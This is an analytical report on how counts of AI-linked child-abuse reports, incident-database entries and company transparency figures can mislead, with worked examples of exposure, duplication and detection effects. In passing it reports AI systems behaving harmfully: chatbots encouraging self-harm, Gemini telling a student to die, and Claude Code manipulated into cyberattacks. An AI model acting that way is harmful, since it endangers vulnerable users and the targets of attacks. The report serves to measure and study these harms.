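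The 4,376 confirmed images came from the public web, and Amazon removed them before any model could learn from them. They reflect both the contents of the web and Amazon's scanning, not harm done by Amazon's AI. A competitor that trained on the same data without checking it would have reported nothing.

### Whether Amazon was right to report so much

Pfefferkorn criticised Amazon's reports but defended its scanning. Amazon was trying to keep abuse images out of its models, and the published count made it look more dangerous than companies that took less care. A low threshold for flagging files also makes sense when the only decision is which ones to discard. Losing a harmless picture matters little when there are billions more, but an abusive picture left in the data might help a model learn to produce similar ones.

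NCMEC complained about Amazon's reports. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*, none of the 1.1 million gave police anything to act on, because Amazon included no location or suspect. NCMEC couldn't trace the images or ask anyone to take them down. The reports arrived at an average of 3,000 a day, and the hotline's staff also have to pick out the cases in which a child is in immediate danger. NCMEC escalated more than 53,000 such urgent reports in 2025.

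Amazon told Bloomberg in January that it lacked the details for an actionable report because of how it had obtained the data. Its later actions weaken that explanation. By late April, human reviewers had checked more than a million detections, and Amazon had given NCMEC the web addresses of the confirmed images where it could. By August, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*, Amazon staff were checking detections from the public web before reporting them, and the reports included the source address and the file.

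Amazon could therefore have used a loose test to decide what to discard and a strict one to decide what to report. Its models would have been just as well protected, and NCMEC would have received about 4,400 usable reports instead of 1.1 million unusable ones. The fines for knowingly failing to report may have encouraged Amazon to send everything, but the duty to report applies to what a company actually knows, and a match that is wrong 250 times out of 251 is hardly knowledge. Pfefferkorn was right to defend the scanning, but her defence doesn't justify reporting matches without reviewing them.

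### What remains of the 1.5 million

NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* breaks down the 1.5 million AI-linked reports of 2025 as follows.

| Subject of the report | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon's training data | 1.1 million |
| CSAM in other companies' training data | over 12,000 |
| Users who generated or possessed AI-generated CSAM | over 7,000 |
| Users who tried to generate it by uploading a file with a text prompt | over 30,000 |
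| Users who used AI to alter or engage with a CSAM file, with no text prompt | over 145,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | over 3,000 |
| Some link to AI, but its role unclear | over 133,000 |

Without Amazon's retracted reports, about 400,000 remain. The categories below Amazon's in the table total only about 330,000, so some 70,000 reports are unaccounted for. They may belong with the unclear ones. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) puts the number of unclear reports at more than 200,000, which matches the sum of the 133,000 and the missing 70,000.

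Fewer than one in 200 of the 1.5 million reports fall in the row that best fits the headlines of 2025, users generating or possessing AI-made abuse images. NCMEC also gives a broader figure of more than 182,000 reports about offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" such images. That figure combines three rows of the table, and most of it comes from the 145,000 reports without a text prompt. Some of those users may have wanted to alter an image, but others may have had a different purpose. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) reports that some users upload abuse images and ask the chatbot to describe them. Uploading such an image is a serious crime either way, but it isn't always an attempt to make a new one.

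Amazon's retraction of its false positives also reduces the increase in AI-linked reports between 2024 and 2025 from 22-fold to about sixfold (67,000 to 400,000). The increase at other companies may have been larger. Amazon's AI division filed 30,759 reports in 2024, and if the 67,000 included them, other companies' reports rose about elevenfold, from about 36,000 to about 400,000.

NCMEC's breakdown, published in March, shows many AI-linked reports but few that clearly involved AI-made images. That makes it hard to accept in full what Pfefferkorn concluded in January, that reports of AI-generated abuse images were very few and had not increased massively. She relied on a remark by Fallon McNulty, the CyberTipline's director, that AI-related reports from companies other than Amazon came in "really, really small volumes".

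A comparison with 2023 is less useful because NCMEC gave companies a way to mark files as AI-generated only in October of that year. For most of 2023, the reporting form made such cases easy to miss. EconoTimes reports that Childlight, a child-safety research institute, calculated an increase of more than 8,400% from that year's 4,700 reports. Childlight cautions that reporting practices can create the appearance of a surge.

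The retraction also cuts Amazon's share of the CSAM found in training data in 2025 from 99% of the reports companies originally filed to about a quarter of confirmed images. Amazon accounted for 4,376 of these images and other companies for more than 12,000, assuming that all of theirs were genuine. (In January, NCMEC had told Bloomberg that the other companies sent only "a handful" of such reports, which is hard to reconcile with 12,000.) Google and OpenAI said they had found and reported possible CSAM in training data. Anthropic said it searches its own training data and had reported none.

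### OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

Most reports from chatbot companies are about what users do, so they are more relevant to product safety than Amazon's were. Three companies have published totals.

| Company | Period | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | January–June 2025 | 75,027 |
| OpenAI | January–June 2026 | 126,597 |
| Anthropic | January–June 2026 | 15,079 |
| xAI | All of 2025 | over 135,000 |
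| xAI | 1 January–22 April 2026 | over 127,000 |

OpenAI's latest figure, from its *Trust & transparency*, is 69% higher than a year earlier. The company compares uploads with hashes of known abuse images and uses a classifier made by Thorn, a child-safety non-profit, to find new ones. It reports both uploads and requests. A request that ChatGPT refuses can add as much to the count as one it fulfills, so a company whose model refused every request for abusive images could still have a high count. The increase could come from more users, more attempts per user or better detection, and the totals don't separate these.

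A new classifier that OpenAI announced in November 2026 could affect its later report counts. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. If a company reported every flagged image, switching to such a classifier would nearly halve its count with no change in harm. If its staff removed false alarms before reporting, the count should stay about the same, and they would have about half as many images to review.

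OpenAI also added a warning that interrupts people who try to find abusive material in ChatGPT and pauses their access for 24 hours. Repeated violations may lead to a report to the authorities. OpenAI's count of reports could fall because the warning deters people, or because of the new policy itself if OpenAI used to report some of these people after one attempt.

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) is more informative because it splits the company's reports by how Anthropic found the material. Hash matching accounted for 12,614 of the 15,079 reports, the classifier for new images for 2,018, and other cases such as grooming and trafficking for 193. (These add up to 254 fewer than the total.) About 84% of the reports therefore concerned uploaded copies of images that analysts had already catalogued. These reports show that people upload abuse images to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot,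 but they are very weak evidence of what Claude produces.

The split also shows how much the count depends on hash matching. Without it, Anthropic would have filed about 2,500 reports, unless its classifier had caught some of the known images too. A competitor with identical users and no hash matching could therefore have filed about a sixth as many reports and looked safer.

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, tripled its pace of reporting from about 370 reports a day in 2025 to more than 1,100 a day in early 2026. Fernández (2026), xAI's head of government affairs for the Americas, told Grassley that the company had filed over 135,000 reports in 2025 and over 127,000 more by 22 April 2026.

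Some of the new reports may be resubmissions of old ones. NCMEC had complained that more than 90% of xAI's reports contained too little information about the user to be useful, and by 10 January xAI had resubmitted reports on 28,255 users with more detail. If each user accounted for one resubmission and all of them counted towards 2026, they would make up 22% of that year's reports, and the daily pace would still have more than doubled without them. If xAI resubmitted all its 2025 reports, they could account for nearly the whole increase.

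Ranking the three companies on these totals would be a mistake. OpenAI's count for early 2026 is more than eight times Anthropic's, but the totals aren't adjusted for how many people use each service. Measuring how many abusive images Grok makes would require a sample of its output.

### Reports, users and files

Two companies with the same users and tools could still have different counts because they divide cases into reports differently. In notes on its figures for early 2025, OpenAI says it may file several reports about one user or image, and files supplementary reports when it learns more about a serious case. One report can also contain many files.

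Suppose a user uploads the same ten images in three separate conversations. If Provider A reports each conversation, it files three reports containing 30 files in total. If Provider B groups the same uploads by account, it files one report. Both companies have found one offender and ten distinct images, but A's report count is three times B's.

The differences are at least as large in practice. Amazon's photo-storage service reported 21,437 images from 3,069 accounts in 2025, about seven per account. If the 28,255 users in xAI's resubmission were everyone it had reported in 2025, xAI filed nearly five reports per user. Companies sent NCMEC 29.4 million images and 26.3 million videos in 2025, but fewer than half of the images and only 28% of the videos were distinct. Images of one child have appeared in submissions to NCMEC more than 1.4 million times over 20 years.

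People who quote the total number of reports often overlook that it isn't a count of children. End OSEAC Coalition's *STOP CSAM Letter*, which asks Congress to pass a child-protection bill, cites the more than 21 million reports made in 2025 and says each "represents a real child". About a million of those reports were Amazon's false positives, and many of the others repeat the same images. The number of children is therefore much smaller, though still terrible, and can't be worked out from the number of reports.

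A change in how reports are counted can also look like a change in the amount of crime. The total for all companies fell from 36.2 million reports in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024. Souras of NCMEC told Congress that in March 2024 Meta, historically the largest reporter, had begun combining reports about the same viral image into one. NCMEC had expected a large drop for this reason. Bundling may not account for the whole drop, but someone who saw only the two totals might have concluded that online child abuse had fallen by 43%.

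Meta's count, by contrast, rose when it extended its scanning of Instagram in mid-2025 and sent NCMEC a burst of near-duplicate reports. In a letter to Grassley, Meta (2026) argued that its high numbers reflect its investment in detection, not a worse problem on its apps. The argument has some merit, since Meta does search hard. But the company has an obvious interest in making it, and the numbers can't confirm it, just as they couldn't for the Los Angeles police.

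### Trafficking reports before and after the REPORT Act

Companies filed 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023, the year before the REPORT Act made such reports compulsory, and 105,877 in 2025, the first full year under the new law. More than a third of all trafficking reports the CyberTipline has received since it opened in 1998 arrived in 2025.

Trafficking can hardly have increased twelvefold in two years, so most of the rise in reports must come from companies' behaviour. It is harder to tell whether companies were passing on cases they already knew about or finding new ones. The Act doesn't require anyone to search, but Meta says that it set up 16 projects to comply and that the rise in its reports of online enticement partly reflects wider detection. A duty to report may therefore lead companies to detect a larger share of cases, as well as to report a larger share of those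 they detect. If other companies are still building their systems, 2025 may be a poor baseline for later years.

The number of reports that reach the police can change for still more mundane reasons. In September 2025, Meta and NCMEC introduced a separate category for less urgent sexual messages to children, which was supposed to keep them out of the main queue of local police units. According to Meta, a coding error at NCMEC kept sending these reports to the police until January 2026. Correcting the error cut the number of non-CSAM reports the units received from Meta by about 45%. This drop came from a change in how reports were sorted, so it isn't evidence that children were in less danger.

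### When a low count is the warning sign

Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, filed about 65,000 reports in 2025, far fewer than Meta's nearly 11 million. NCMEC described Roblox as a primary place where suspects meet and recruit children for *sadistic online exploitation*, in which groups push children into harming themselves or others. It was concerned that Roblox had filed very few reports of this abuse compared with the number NCMEC received from the public about the platform.

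A comparison with public tips can work because exposure and the harm rate cancel out. If the company and the public are both drawing on the same harms, then

company reports ÷ public tips = company's sensitivity ÷ public's sensitivity

Suppose the public sends a tip about one in every 100 harms at Providers A and B. A has 1,000 harms and receives 10 tips, while B has 2,000 harms and receives 20. A has filed 900 reports, or 90 per tip, and B has filed 150, or 7.5 per tip. A's ratio is 12 times B's, and its sensitivity is also 12 times B's. An outsider who knew only the number of tips and reports could tell that A searches better, even though its higher report count makes it look worse.

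The method assumes that the public is equally likely to notice and report harm at both companies. But children may be less likely than adults to contact a hotline, and a scandal in the news can prompt many tips about one company. Another possible explanation in Roblox's case is that suspects meet children there and then move them to a different app. Roblox may then see only an innocent-looking first conversation, while the parents who contact NCMEC also know what happened on the other app.

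Labelling may also have played a part. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Holds Big Tech's Feet to the Fire* lists the changes Roblox promised, which include starting to tag cases of sadistic exploitation in its reports. Some of the missing cases may already have been in the 65,000 under another label. Either way, NCMEC had good reason to ask, and the low number did not show that such exploitation was rare on Roblox.

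Company labels can also understate AI's role in abuse. Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 images and videos in CyberTipline reports as AI-generated. The reporting companies had labelled just over 11,000 files that way. If NCMEC's labels are right, companies correctly labelled at most about 7% of the AI-generated files they reported.

The official record has been wrong about AI in both directions. Amazon ticked the AI box on hundreds of thousands of reports that involved no AI-generated images, while other companies reported well over 100,000 AI-generated files without saying that they were AI-generated. Those companies had found the abuse, but many of the files will have come from social networks and storage services, which have no easy way of knowing how a user made a picture. NCMEC's staff can make mistakes too, and they will probably miss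 more AI images as these become harder to tell from photographs.

### Images that a watchdog finds for itself

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that monitors abuse material around the world, assesses images itself. According to *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026), it found 6,310 AI-generated images that met the legal definition of child sexual abuse in the first six months of 2026. It found about 4,500 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate in 2026 was 2.8 times the 2025 rate.

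The IWF's count is better evidence of growth than a rise in ticked boxes, because the IWF judges each image against a legal standard and doesn't need an AI company to come forward. But the count still depends on how hard the IWF looked. If it had more analysts in 2026, or searched sites where AI images are common, it would have found more even if the number online hadn't increased. The count is also small beside the CyberTipline's millions, and it depends as much on how many images the IWF can assess as on how many exist.

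Percentages can make such growth look more extreme than it is. HEJNU's *AI accelerates online child sexual exploitation as global reports surge* cites an IWF finding that AI-generated abuse videos increased by 26,385% in one year. That means about 265 times as many videos, which is alarming, but a rise from only ten videos to about 2,650 would produce the same percentage. The starting number matters more than usual here because a new technology always starts near zero.

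The IWF's totals can't be used to rank AI providers either, because an abusive image found online usually doesn't show whose software made it. Amazon adds an invisible watermark to every picture its own image models generate, which could help investigators trace one back to the company. Pictures from a company that adds no watermark lack this clue. Watermarking could therefore increase the number of known cases linked to Amazon, as its scanning did.

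## Incident databases built from news reports

The CyberTipline covers one kind of harm. For most other kinds, the closest thing to a public record is a group of databases that collect news stories about AI incidents. Researchers use them to study which harms are common and which companies are involved, but a company's total also depends on how closely journalists cover it.

### Three databases and their definitions

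The AI Incident Database (AIID) takes submissions from the public, mostly news articles, and human editors check them and group articles about the same incident. The aviation industry's shared accident records inspired its founders (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025, *From Incidents to Insights*). The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository also reviews submissions from the public. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which is largely automatic. A news service supplies clusters of articles, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly have led to harm) and irrelevant stories.

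| | AIID | AIAAIC | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as an incident | An alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system | A sudden event that becomes public and causes disruption, loss or crisis | An event or series of events in which AI directly or indirectly leads to harm |
| Size | 1,460 incidents (mid-2026) | 905 incidents (May 2024) | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards (mid-2026) |

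AIAAIC's definition of an incident excludes harms that never become public. It also requires an incident to be "sudden." Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, point out that AIID and AIAAIC both record single events, so harms that build up over months or years rarely appear in them. However, AIAAIC also lists some cases that a stricter definition might exclude, such as Adobe training an image generator on a competitor's pictures, an example given by Agarwal and Nene (2025) in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*.

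The choice of database can greatly change a count. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children, of which 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. They removed duplicates, so the two smaller databases may hold more of these cases than the figures suggest, but the gap is still very large.

### Several entries for one event, one entry for thousands of people

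The OECD monitor processes articles in a rolling four-day window, so if a newspaper covers a death in March and the family sues in June, the monitor may list two incidents. Mengesha and colleagues found 77 entries from 2025 about chatbots encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual cases remained.

Duplicates probably inflate famous companies' totals more than others'. Stories about famous companies tend to stay in the news longer, through lawsuits, hearings and anniversary articles, and the monitor may create another entry for the same incident each time.

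Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, merged the three databases and counted later lawsuits and investigations as part of the original incident. They also used a language model to remove OECD entries in which no harm occurred or AI played no part. This left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026, of which 6,129 came from the OECD monitor alone. When their instructions did not settle whether two records described the same incident, the model kept them separate, because a wrong merger would erase a real case, so some duplicates will remain.

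An entry can also stand for any number of victims. Two of Alphabet's incidents from November 2024 each count once. In one, its Gemini chatbot told a student to die. In the other, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Mengesha and colleagues found 21 AIID entries from 2025 for scams that use deepfakes to sell fake investments. A language model estimated that these entries represented between 23 and 970,166 victims.

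### From event to entry

A harm has to pass several stages before it becomes an entry, and it can drop out at any of them.

*Detection* comes first, because somebody has to notice the harm. If a credit-scoring model rejects someone because of her postcode, she may never learn why. Among incidents involving children, Jiao and colleagues found that the most common harm to an individual child was sexualisation, with 316 cases. They warn that this reflects what reaches the press. Children who slowly become dependent on a chatbot do so in private, and there may never be a single event for a journalist to report.

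At the *attribution* stage, somebody has to recognise that AI was involved and, for a count by company, identify whose AI it was. Of the 9,001 incidents, 3,828 involved malicious use, such as scams and deepfakes. In 1,706 of these, Allmendinger and colleagues could find no named organisation that had provided or deployed the AI system. A company whose image generator is popular with scammers can therefore have a low total, while a carmaker is almost certain to be named after a crash.

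*Recording* means that evidence of the harm exists and survives. In Westfield, New Jersey, students circulated fake nude images of girls at their high school, but the police had trouble investigating because they had recovered none of the images. The case still became one of the best-documented in the AIID, according to Richards and colleagues, because parents organised and the press covered it. A similar case in a town with less vocal parents might have gone unrecorded.

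*Disclosure* depends on whether whoever holds the evidence makes it public, and companies seldom do. Allmendinger and colleagues examined 1,901 incidents involving companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and found that the companies had reported only 33 of them in their filings. For the rest, the public has to rely on other company statements, victims, courts, regulators and journalists.

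The last stage is *capture*, when a published report enters a database. The AIID relies mostly on English-language sources and a few enthusiasts. In May 2024, Agarwal and Nene found that four named people had submitted about half of its incidents. The United States accounted for 47% of AIAAIC's incidents and India for 2%. The AIID had seven incidents about police use of ShotSpotter, which locates gunfire from sound recordings. Richards and colleagues note that a small team of the database's own editors had submitted many of the reports, so that count may partly reflect what those editors cared about.

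Small advantages multiply across the stages. Suppose Provider A is a household name with 1,000 harms and Provider B is obscure, with 2,000. If each of A's harms is 1.5 times as likely as one of B's to pass each of the five stages, it is about 7.6 times as likely to reach the database (1.5⁵). If 1% of B's harms get in, B has 20 entries and A has about 76.

### Which companies have the most entries

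In May 2024, Tesla led the AIID's list of companies that used the AI systems involved in incidents, with 39, followed by Facebook with 36, Google with 28, Amazon with 21 and OpenAI with 20. The order is different in the merged data, which run to early September 2026. Among companies that file with the SEC, Alphabet had the most incidents, and together with Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft it accounted for 76% of the 1,901 incidents. OpenAI was outside that sample because it did not file with the SEC, but it had more incidents than any company in it except Alphabet. TikTok, Anthropic and X came next among the companies outside the sample.

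Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether companies had warned investors about each type of harm. In half of the 1,901 incidents, the company's filings did not mention that type of risk either before the incident or in the next report. The filings covered 67% of system failures, such as crashes and false information, but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the supply of reliable news. They conclude that companies disclose what might cost them money. The absence of a harm from a company's filings is therefore not evidence that the databases count too many incidents for that company.

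Size must explain part of the ranking. Alphabet and Meta have billions of users, and at the same rate of harm, a company whose products are used more will have more harm. Alphabet's total also combines very different products, including a search engine and a chatbot. But size can't explain the whole ranking. Tesla had more AIID entries than Facebook in 2024, although far more people use Facebook than drive a Tesla. Cars may be more dangerous than social networks, but a crash is also much easier to notice and attribute than the effect of a recommended post.

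Fame is hard to separate from size, because the largest companies are usually the best known. US regulators require companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving, so an analyst could try to separate the two by checking what share of each company's reported crashes also appears in the AIID. If equally serious crashes were three times as likely to appear when a famous company was involved, that ratio would directly measure the advantage fame gives at the later stages. The result would apply only to cars, though, and chatbots have no comparable register.

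A company's incident count also depends on its position in the supply chain. The main count in the 2026 study leaves out companies that only supplied a component, such as the language model inside another firm's product. Including these suppliers added just 53 incidents to the 1,901. The true effect may be larger, since news stories don't always name the model behind a product.

The effect of openness depends on whether one counts entries or victims. The 33 incidents that companies reported in their filings make up less than 2% of the 1,901, so this kind of openness can hardly explain the ranking. But companies also disclose incidents elsewhere. In November 2025, Anthropic revealed that a state-sponsored group had manipulated its coding tool, Claude Code, to attack financial institutions, technology companies and government agencies. Without that announcement, outsiders would probably not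 have known which AI the attackers had used. A competitor that found the same thing and kept quiet would have had one fewer recorded incident. And when researchers count the people each entry represents, a single disclosure can outweigh all other entries combined, as happened with chatbots and self-harm.

### A method that separates harm from exposure

Mengesha and colleagues propose a framework for checking whether one narrowly defined harm is growing faster than the use that leads to it, rather than for ranking companies.

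The analyst first writes a *monitoring question* with four parts: a subject, an opportunity for harm, a risk event and a timeframe. In the self-harm case, the subject is conversations between US users and chatbots. The opportunity arises when a user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is the chatbot encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it, and the timeframe is a calendar year. These four parts define in advance what the analyst will count, which the databases' broad definitions do not.

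The next step is to estimate harm and exposure separately for two periods. The evidence for each estimate belongs to one of four tiers:

1. An authoritative source gives the number directly, as official crash reports do.
2. The analyst combines several partial sources. Incident databases supply a minimum for the harm, since at least the recorded cases took place.
3. Experts suggest a plausible range.
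4. The analyst abstains, because the range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts can't agree.

The weaker of the two estimates sets the confidence in the result. The analyst then works out whether exposure and the harm rate rose or fell, which gives one of four classifications:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm rate rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm rate falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

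"Mitigating" can sound more reassuring than it should. If exposure triples while the harm rate halves, the total harm still rises by half.

Because the estimates are rough, the analyst also gives each one an uncertainty factor. A factor of two means the true value has a 95% chance of lying between half and double the estimate. A computer repeatedly draws random values from these ranges and records how often each classification results. If either trend is within about 5% of flat, the draw counts as unclassifiable.

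Mengesha and colleagues abstained in three of their five worked cases: deepfake investment scams, AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms, and wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors. The arrests show why abstaining can be sensible. The AIID's matching entries covered six wrongful arrests in 2022 and between 15 and 71 in 2024, while the American Civil Liberties Union's list had two cases in each year. The AIID entries suggest that wrongful arrests at least doubled, but the other list suggests no change. Both sources miss any arrest that never reached a court or a newspaper.

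### Chatbots and self-harm

For the self-harm question, the AIID contained two matching entries from 2024, both about individual suicides, and 12 from 2025. Of the 2025 entries, six were about individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, three were about safety tests in which chatbots had given dangerous replies, and three were about the problem in general. A language model estimated how many harms each entry represented, and its estimates totaled two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025.

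Nearly all of that increase came from two of the general entries. One was about chatbot characters that appeared designed to promote suicide and other harms. The other was based on figures OpenAI had published about how many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal thinking. If OpenAI had not published those figures, that entry would not exist and the total would almost certainly be lower.

A user who shows signs of suicidal thinking has not necessarily received a bad reply, so this total is not really a lower bound on harm, although Mengesha and colleagues treat it as one. In the framework's own terms, such users count toward exposure rather than harm. The number of individual cases is a safer minimum, and it rose only from two to six. Even if the underlying rate had not changed, at least six of the eight cases would fall in the second year by chance about one time in seven.

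The flawed lower bound hardly affects the result, because the main estimates are in the millions. To make them, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that the number of Americans using a chatbot each week grew from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They multiplied that number by OpenAI's figure for the share of users who discuss suicide each week, and by the share of replies that OpenAI had judged undesirable. They put that last share at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. These figures produce the totals given earlier, including the 4 million harmful conversations in 2025.

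The classifier gave "mitigating" a weight of 58.6%, "unclassifiable" 31.6% and "escalating" 9.8%. These weights include a final adjustment that moves weight to "unclassifiable" when the direction of a trend is in doubt. Without that adjustment, the same inputs give "mitigating" a probability of about 82%.

The calculation relies on OpenAI even more than it first appears. Since the harm estimate is the exposure estimate multiplied by the share of bad replies, the number of users largely cancels out of the harm rate. The fall from 60% to 33% therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI's grades for its own models, which Mengesha and colleagues applied to every other company's chatbot. (The classifier treats the errors in harm and exposure as independent, although many of them are shared, so its weights are only a rough guide.)

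If OpenAI's grades are roughly right, chatbots probably did become safer per conversation. Even if other companies' chatbots handled 40% of these conversations in 2025 and were no better than in 2024, the overall rate would still have fallen from 60% to about 44%.

The level of harm is much less certain. OpenAI graded replies in conversations it described as challenging, and a chatbot will probably do better in ordinary ones, so the true number of harmful conversations could be well below 4 million.

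### When trends are more reliable than levels

Mengesha and colleagues prefer trends to levels because a constant bias cancels out, on condition that the method of measurement does not change.

The self-harm estimate comes close to meeting this condition. In a single report, OpenAI graded successive models on challenging conversations about suicide and self-harm. If its standard was too strict or too lenient, that was probably true for every model, so the improvement between them would still be real. The comparison is weaker for early 2024, because OpenAI gave no grades for the models in use then.

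The number of entries in these databases is an unreliable measure of harm. The OECD monitor's entries on chatbots and self-harm rose from 8 in 2024 to 77 in 2025, while the individual cases behind them rose from one to three. Most of the growth came from repeated coverage and general articles. Someone who used entries to measure harm would have seen a nearly tenfold increase, when the evidence supported at most a modest increase in known cases.

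Changes in attention can make falling harm look like rising harm. Suppose Provider A halves its harms from 1,000 to 500 in the same year that a lawsuit makes it notorious, and the chance that any one harm reaches the database rises from 1% to 4%. A's entries would double from 10 to 20. The count could also fall sharply if a prolific volunteer left, even if the number of harms stayed the same. One person had submitted 23% of the AIID's incidents by May 2024.

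Delays also distort trends. For incidents where Allmendinger and colleagues knew both when the harm began and the date a database listed it under, the median gap was 117 days, and for a quarter of them it was more than 485 days. A database's total for 2025 will therefore include some harms that began earlier and lack some that began in 2025 but had not yet reached the news. Dating each incident by when the harm began puts the known cases in the right year, but the count for the most recent year will still be too low until the late reports arrive.

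## What companies publish about harm on their own services

AI companies see many harms that the press never reports, and some publish figures on what they find. These figures depend on how hard a company looks, which rules it enforces and how it counts, rather than on press coverage.

### Banned accounts

Every six months, Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it has banned from Claude. The first row of the table comes from Anthropic (2025) and the others from later versions of the same page.

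| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Anthropic's bans fell by more than a third in early 2025, then doubled, then rose nearly eightfold in half a year. Misuse of Claude may well have grown, but several other things could also have raised the total, and Anthropic doesn't break down the 11.4 million bans by cause.

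One possible explanation for the rise in bans is growth in the number of users, which would lead to more bans even if people behaved no worse. Anthropic's page doesn't give the number of users, but it would have had to grow nearly eightfold in six months to explain the whole rise.

The rules are another possible cause. In August 2025, Anthropic described the bans as enforcement of its Usage Policy, which sets out prohibited uses of Claude. By January 2026, its description also cited its terms of service and its Supported Region Policy, which limits the countries where people may use Claude. In between, its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) said that companies from places such as China were getting around the regional rules through subsidiaries elsewhere. Someone in an unsupported country who uses Claude to polish a job application breaks the rules without hurting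 anyone, but a ban for that adds as much to the total as a ban for fraud.

But the new wording already applied to the figure for late 2025, when there were only 1.45 million bans. So the wider rules can't explain the jump by themselves, though stricter enforcement of them could. In a statement that The Free Press Journal reported in July 2026, Anthropic said it finds and bans accounts in unsupported regions with "continuous, evolving detection systems". It didn't say how many more accounts those systems now catch. Its transparency page documents only one new detection tool, a classifier for abuse images, and that tool concerns just a few thousand hotline reports.

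Automated sign-ups could also produce millions of bans, because a program can open accounts much faster than a person. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that three Chinese AI companies used to copy Claude's abilities. That is only 0.2% of the 11.4 million, but spammers and resellers may have opened many more.

The share of bans that led to an appeal fell only slightly, from 3.6% to 3.5%. It should have dropped sharply if most of the additional bans had hit machine-made accounts that nobody cared about. The small drop suggests that many of the banned accounts belonged to real people, although fraudsters can automate appeals too, and Anthropic may have made appealing easier.

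Anthropic has documented its rule change and some of the fraudulent accounts, and has described its detection in general terms. It hasn't published how much any of these contributed to the rise.

The share of appeals that succeeded more than tripled, which could mean that Anthropic's detection had become less accurate or its reviewers more generous. If each reversal corrected a mistake, Anthropic wrongly banned at least 42,000 accounts in six months. The total is probably far below the 1.2 million that results from applying the 11% success rate to all bans, because people banned by mistake have more reason to appeal.

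A ban total also counts banned accounts, not offenders. Suppose a scammer opens a new account after every ban. Provider A catches the scammer ten times and records ten bans, while Provider B never notices and records none, so the scammer keeps using a single account there.

The ban total also doesn't reflect how much each account was used. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports an estimate from Anthropic's IPO filing that customers whose use broke its rules brought in 5–7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That figure gives more weight to heavy users, whereas the ban total counts a large paying customer and a bot blocked at sign-up equally. Both figures measure rule-breaking rather than harm.

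Anthropic's usage policy changed again on 12 November 2026. According to the company's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), most of the changes clarify existing rules, but the new version also addresses abusive behaviour towards Anthropic's models. The total for late 2026 will therefore cover two versions of the policy.

Anthropic's total for banned accounts can't be compared with that of its main competitor, OpenAI. OpenAI's transparency page lists its hotline reports and government requests for user data (620 for basic account records and 146 for content in the first half of 2026), but no total for banned accounts. Anthropic's 11.4 million looks alarming partly because readers have no similar figure to compare it with.

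### OpenAI's estimates of distress among users

A rate is more useful than a total, which can rise just because a service has more users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated the rates of three kinds of distress and how much an update to ChatGPT had reduced bad replies.

| What the user's messages suggested | Share of users in a given week | Share of messages | Estimated fall in undesired replies |
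|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 80% |

To produce these figures, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each kind of distress looks like in a conversation and how ChatGPT should respond. Outside clinicians reviewed the definitions. OpenAI then used a detection system to estimate how often such conversations occurred in real use. The table's suicide figures use different definitions, since the share of users includes only explicit signs, while the share of messages also includes implicit ones.

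OpenAI acknowledged that a system sensitive enough to be useful will also flag some people who are fine. Because the reported rates are so low, even rare false alarms could account for much of them. If the system wrongly flagged one ordinary user in 2,000, false alarms would make up 0.05 percentage points of the 0.07% reported for psychosis and mania. OpenAI did not publish the error rates needed to correct for this, and it warned that its estimates might change significantly as its methods improved.

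Even accurate percentages would measure exposure rather than harm. The share of these conversations in which ChatGPT replied badly would be much closer to a harm rate, but OpenAI published only how much that share had fallen in real use. A 65% fall could be from 40% to 14% or from 2% to 0.7%.

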